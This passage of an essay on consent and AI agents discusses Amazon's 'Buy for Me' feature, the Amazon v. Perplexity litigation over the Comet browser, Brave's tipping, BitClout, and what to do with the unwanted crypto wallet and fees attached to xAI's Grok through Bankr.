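Small retailers have recently had an experience much like xAI's. Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature uses an AI agent to buy products from other companies' websites for Amazon's customers. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s AI agents spark backlash from retailers* (2026) reports that the feature covered more than 500,000 products, some from shops that had never agreed to take part. The stationery supplier Hitchcock Paper received dozens of orders for a stress ball it didn't sell. In Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026), the company's owner, Sarah Burzio, says the first unexpected orders didn't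 worry her because "We were getting customers." Then people began to complain about listings that didn't match the products.

Burzio's first reaction counts in favor of linking without permission, since some people are glad to get the business. But Amazon's software made the mistakes, and the shops had to deal with them. xAI was in a similar position after the wallet lost its tokens, though it could have stopped its chatbot from tagging Bankr's bot.

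Being blamed for what others attach to a model can't justify a provider's veto over everything, just as restaurants have to put up with bad reviews and companies with critics and parodies. The argument from blame is strongest for attachments that give a system the power to act, because they make an account's ordinary output dangerous. It is weaker for a directory entry that accurately describes Grok and is labeled as not written by xAI, and weakest for a token that only uses a similar name.

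AI companies could also use a right to refuse against competitors, or against tools that their own customers have chosen. Perplexity, whose AskPerplexity account could itself receive an unwanted wallet, has been fighting such a refusal by Amazon. Its Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for a user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that it would not allow this. Perplexity went ahead and declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block them.

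Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal anti-hacking law and its California counterpart, and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. Amazon said publicly that apps offering to buy from other businesses should "respect service provider decisions whether or not to participate". Perplexity argued that Amazon was trying to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). The digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, the browser maker Mozilla and others supported Perplexity in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026).

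On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. Comet's assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user was accessing Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. They added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute and the ACLU had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

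Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Constantin (2026) writes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both moves rely on contract law. The appeals court had noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

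Amazon has given people reason to suspect its motives, because it has its own AI shopping tools and offered small retailers only an email opt-out while demanding that Perplexity respect Amazon's refusal. In comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman accepts that companies need some power to keep hostile visitors off their servers, but expects them to claim more of it than they should have.

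Comet's users shop through their own Amazon accounts and spend their own money, but the posts that moved Grok's tokens went out under xAI's name, and xAI had not signed up with Bankr. A right to refuse could be limited to connections that let the operator's own account hold, spend or sign for something. xAI could then refuse a wallet for @grok, but it couldn't stop a trader from following Grok's advice on Bankr or connecting their own wallet to an AI assistant.

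The right to refuse should also belong to the account operator. Suppose a developer builds a trading bot on one of SpaceXSI's models and asks Bankr for a wallet. SpaceXSI can object under its contract with the developer, but it shouldn't get a separate veto over Bankr's service. That veto would let a model provider push every bot built on its models toward a payment service it preferred. X, which belongs to the same corporate group as SpaceXSI, has been developing its own payment service. Choosing X's service over Bankr's for Grok's own account would be an ordinary business decision.

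### The cost of asking

A platform can ask a person on X for consent with one message. For a chatbot, it has to write to the company that runs it, because a question posted to Grok would get only Grok's answer, not the company's. That is more work, but few AI accounts are as well known as Grok, and Bankr needed to send only one email before Grok's first token.

The larger drawback may be slower growth. The browser company Brave faced this problem in 2018. Its users could use a crypto token called BAT to tip websites and video creators, including creators who had never joined. The Block's *Brave browser is collecting donations on your behalf* (2018) describes how the British YouTuber Tom Scott learned that Brave was collecting tips for him. The tipping banner showed his photograph beside the word "Welcome", so he at first thought someone had registered in his name. When he asked Brave to refund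 the donors, a spokesperson said that refunds were impossible because tips were anonymous.

Brave emailed a site's owner only after $100 worth of tokens had built up, so people who received less might never have heard from the company. Scott wanted Brave to ask creators first. Brendan Eich, Brave's co-founder, disliked the idea because he thought it would hold back growth.

Public criticism led Brave to apologize within days. It promised to label creators who had not joined, stopped showing their channel images and planned an opt-out. By 27 December Eich had said that Brave would restrict tips funded with users' own money to creators who opted in. In May 2019 the company told The Next Web (2019) that a tip to someone who hadn't joined would stay in the sender's browser and return to the sender after 90 days if nobody claimed it. More recently, *About Brave Rewards BAT*, a guide from Brave's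 payment partner Uphold, describes tips as a way to support "Verified Creators".

Brave may have grown more slowly, but its tipping service survived. The 2019 design also shows that a platform doesn't need an answer from everyone it asks. If the sender keeps the money until the recipient accepts, a recipient who doesn't answer loses nothing.

Some people object to requiring permission at all, however easy it is to get. Nobody needs permission to link to a website or email a stranger, and many useful services exist because their developers didn't have to ask. People who build on blockchains value the same freedom. If every new tool needed approval from every company it mentioned, large companies would have a say over many small projects.

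Regulating transfers between addresses would be hopeless, and the openness of the Base network is a good reason not to try. But openness is a poor defense of Bankr, a service that chooses which posts to act on. Anyone can send tokens on the network without Bankr, but the stranger who spent Grok's tokens in May 2026 needed Bankr to do it. Requiring Bankr to ask before acting on a chatbot's posts would leave the network just as open.

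California has already imposed a rule like this on food delivery apps. Some apps had listed restaurants without asking, and restaurants complained that customers blamed them for outdated menus and late, cold meals. Since January 2021, the state's Fair Food Delivery Act has barred a delivery platform from arranging orders from a restaurant that hasn't expressly agreed. The legislature had to make the apps respect restaurants' decisions, though Amazon's statement about Perplexity cites food delivery apps as businesses that respect such decisions.

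The law applies to the company between the diner and the restaurant. Diners can still phone a restaurant or send a friend to collect a meal, and the apps still operate in the state. A similar rule for wallets would apply to Bankr, and people could still send tokens to each other. It would be harder to enforce, however, because restaurant delivery needs a local driver, while a wallet service can run from almost anywhere, and Bankr's founder uses a pseudonym. X could enforce the rule more easily than a state could, because bots like Bankr's need access to X's API.

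### Silence and the people who bought the token

The social network BitClout used people's identities without their consent on a much larger scale. It launched in March 2021 with profiles of 15,000 well-known people, copied from Twitter, and let users trade a coin tied to each person's reputation. BitClout said it had reserved the profiles to prevent impersonation. To claim a profile, the person had to post about BitClout on Twitter, and the post also advertised the site. By about mid-April, at least 80 people had done so, or roughly one in 190.

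Nearly all of the other 14,920 were silent, but that doesn't mean they consented to a market in their reputations. Many had probably never heard of BitClout, and some objected as soon as they did. Singapore's prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, said he had nothing to do with the platform and asked it to take down his name and photograph. Lawyers for Brandon Curtis sent a letter demanding the removal of his profile, citing California's law on the use of a person's name and likeness. BitClout then stopped listing his coin on its website, but buyers could still find it by searching for his original username.

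No court ruled on whether BitClout had needed consent. In July 2024 US authorities brought criminal and civil cases against its founder, Nader al-Naji. Prosecutors dropped the criminal case in February 2025, and the Securities and Exchange Commission dismissed its own in March 2026. The cases concerned fraud and unregistered securities, so the way they ended doesn't show that BitClout was entitled to reserve profiles without consent.

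xAI's silence is harder to excuse, since it probably knew about Grok's wallet, but it still amounted to toleration at most. A platform that wants a clear answer can write to the operator, give it a deadline and close the wallet if no reply comes. A company that wants the money would then have every reason to answer.

Refusing late can hurt people who have already bought the token. If xAI had disowned DRB when its price peaked, far more money would have been at stake than on the first day. Some buyers would have had a fair complaint, because Grok had been promoting DRB from xAI's official account.

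These losses are a stronger argument against delaying a refusal than against refusing. A buyer who pays extra because they wrongly believe xAI is involved will probably lose that extra money whenever the truth comes out. If xAI stays silent to protect current holders, more people will buy under the same mistaken belief. Steinberger's refusal of all coins may have added to the crash of a token based on his project, but it left later buyers little room for misunderstanding.

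An operator can still limit the damage. It should publish the refusal to everyone at once, since anyone who hears about it early could sell to people who haven't. It should also say exactly what it is refusing, because holders can learn more from "We did not create this token and will not take its fees" than from a deleted post or a vague warning about scams. Most importantly, it should not sell the wallet's tokens on the day it refuses.

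### A refused wallet that holds $500,000

On 13 March 2025, The Block reported that Grok's wallet had collected more than half a million dollars in fees. Bankr had already stopped responding to Grok's posts, so for the time being the money couldn't be moved that way. But if xAI had told Bankr that day that it didn't want the wallet, someone would still have had to decide where the money should go.

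Returning the assets sounds fairest, and gifts can go back to the sending address shown on the ledger. Bankr, for example, could have returned the 5 million Bankr tokens that let Grok launch DRB. The trading fees are much harder to return. At 0.4% of each trade, $500,000 in fees means $125 million in trades. If the average trade was $500, that is 250,000 refunds of $2 each. Software could calculate and send these, but the most money would go to whoever had traded the most, including automated traders who may have made a good profit. The traders had also received what they paid for, since their trades went through.

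Burning tokens means sending them to an address from which nobody can spend them. By the end of March, Grok's wallet held about 1.2% of all DRB. Burning that share would have avoided a large sale and increased every other holder's portion of the supply by about 1.2%, though this would have been little compensation for buyers hurt by the refusal. Burning the ether would have made no sense, because almost anyone can use ether. Bankr's founder had suggested spending the money on DRB and burning that, but then the refused money would have funded a campaign to push up the price of a token xAI had just disowned.

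The makers of several joke currencies sent Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, a much larger number of unsolicited tokens, including about half of all Shiba Inu tokens (SHIB). In May 2021 he donated 50 trillion SHIB, worth about $1 billion at the time, to a Covid relief fund in India. SHIB's price fell by more than a third within a day. A few days later he burned roughly 410 trillion more, about 41% of the original supply, and set aside the rest for charity. He wrote that he didn't want the power these holdings gave him, and asked future issuers not to send him tokens without his consent.

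The tokens Buterin destroyed were worth more than $6 billion at the market price, but he could never have sold that many at anything close to it. The donation did some good, at the expense of SHIB holders who had assumed he would never touch the tokens. Grok's wallet would have posed less of a problem, because much of its balance was in ether, which a charity could have sold without affecting DRB. The charity would have to agree, and some wouldn't want money from a disputed joke token.

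Buterin could also decide alone, because he held the keys to an address he had set up himself. xAI would first have had to take control of the wallet, and a company that wants nothing to do with a wallet can't also decide how to spend what is in it. Choosing a charity would probably have counted legally as accepting the money, so xAI would have lost its right to disclaim the gift and might also have owed tax.

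Escrow, in which a third party holds assets until agreed conditions are met, would have allowed more time, but Brave's experience shows what can go wrong. In 2018, Brave indefinitely held tokens that users had bought for unregistered creators, while unclaimed promotional tokens could go back to its own pool. Brave wrote in a blog post that the waiting period before that happened was a year, but The Block, citing the terms of service, reported 90 days. Brave denied ever keeping donations for itself. A critic quoted by The Block still compared the system to collecting money for an injured friend and leaving it in your own bank account until he asks for it.

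An escrow for Grok's wallet would therefore have needed a holder other than Bankr, a published deadline and a destination that nobody could change later. If three separate organizations had each held a key to the wallet, and every payment had required two of the keys, no single organization could have taken the money. The DRB could still have lost almost all its value during the wait, so burning is the best option for it and escrow is best suited to the ether.

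None of the obvious candidates should have the final say over the ether. Bankr earns money from trading, and its founder had already favored one use of the funds. DRB holders would tend to vote for whatever raised the price of DRB. xAI, having refused the money, could reasonably insist only that nobody spend it in Grok's name. The fairest solution would have been for Bankr to publish a rule before the first fee arrived, when nobody knew how much money there would be. For example, refused fees could go to a named charity after a year unless someone proves a better claim.

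If xAI had neither claimed nor refused the money, state laws on unclaimed property might have offered a way to handle it. US states take custody of abandoned bank balances, commonly after three to five years without contact from the owner, and hold them in case the owner comes forward. A state would be a slow custodian for a chatbot's crypto, but it wouldn't send the money to a stranger because of a post on X.
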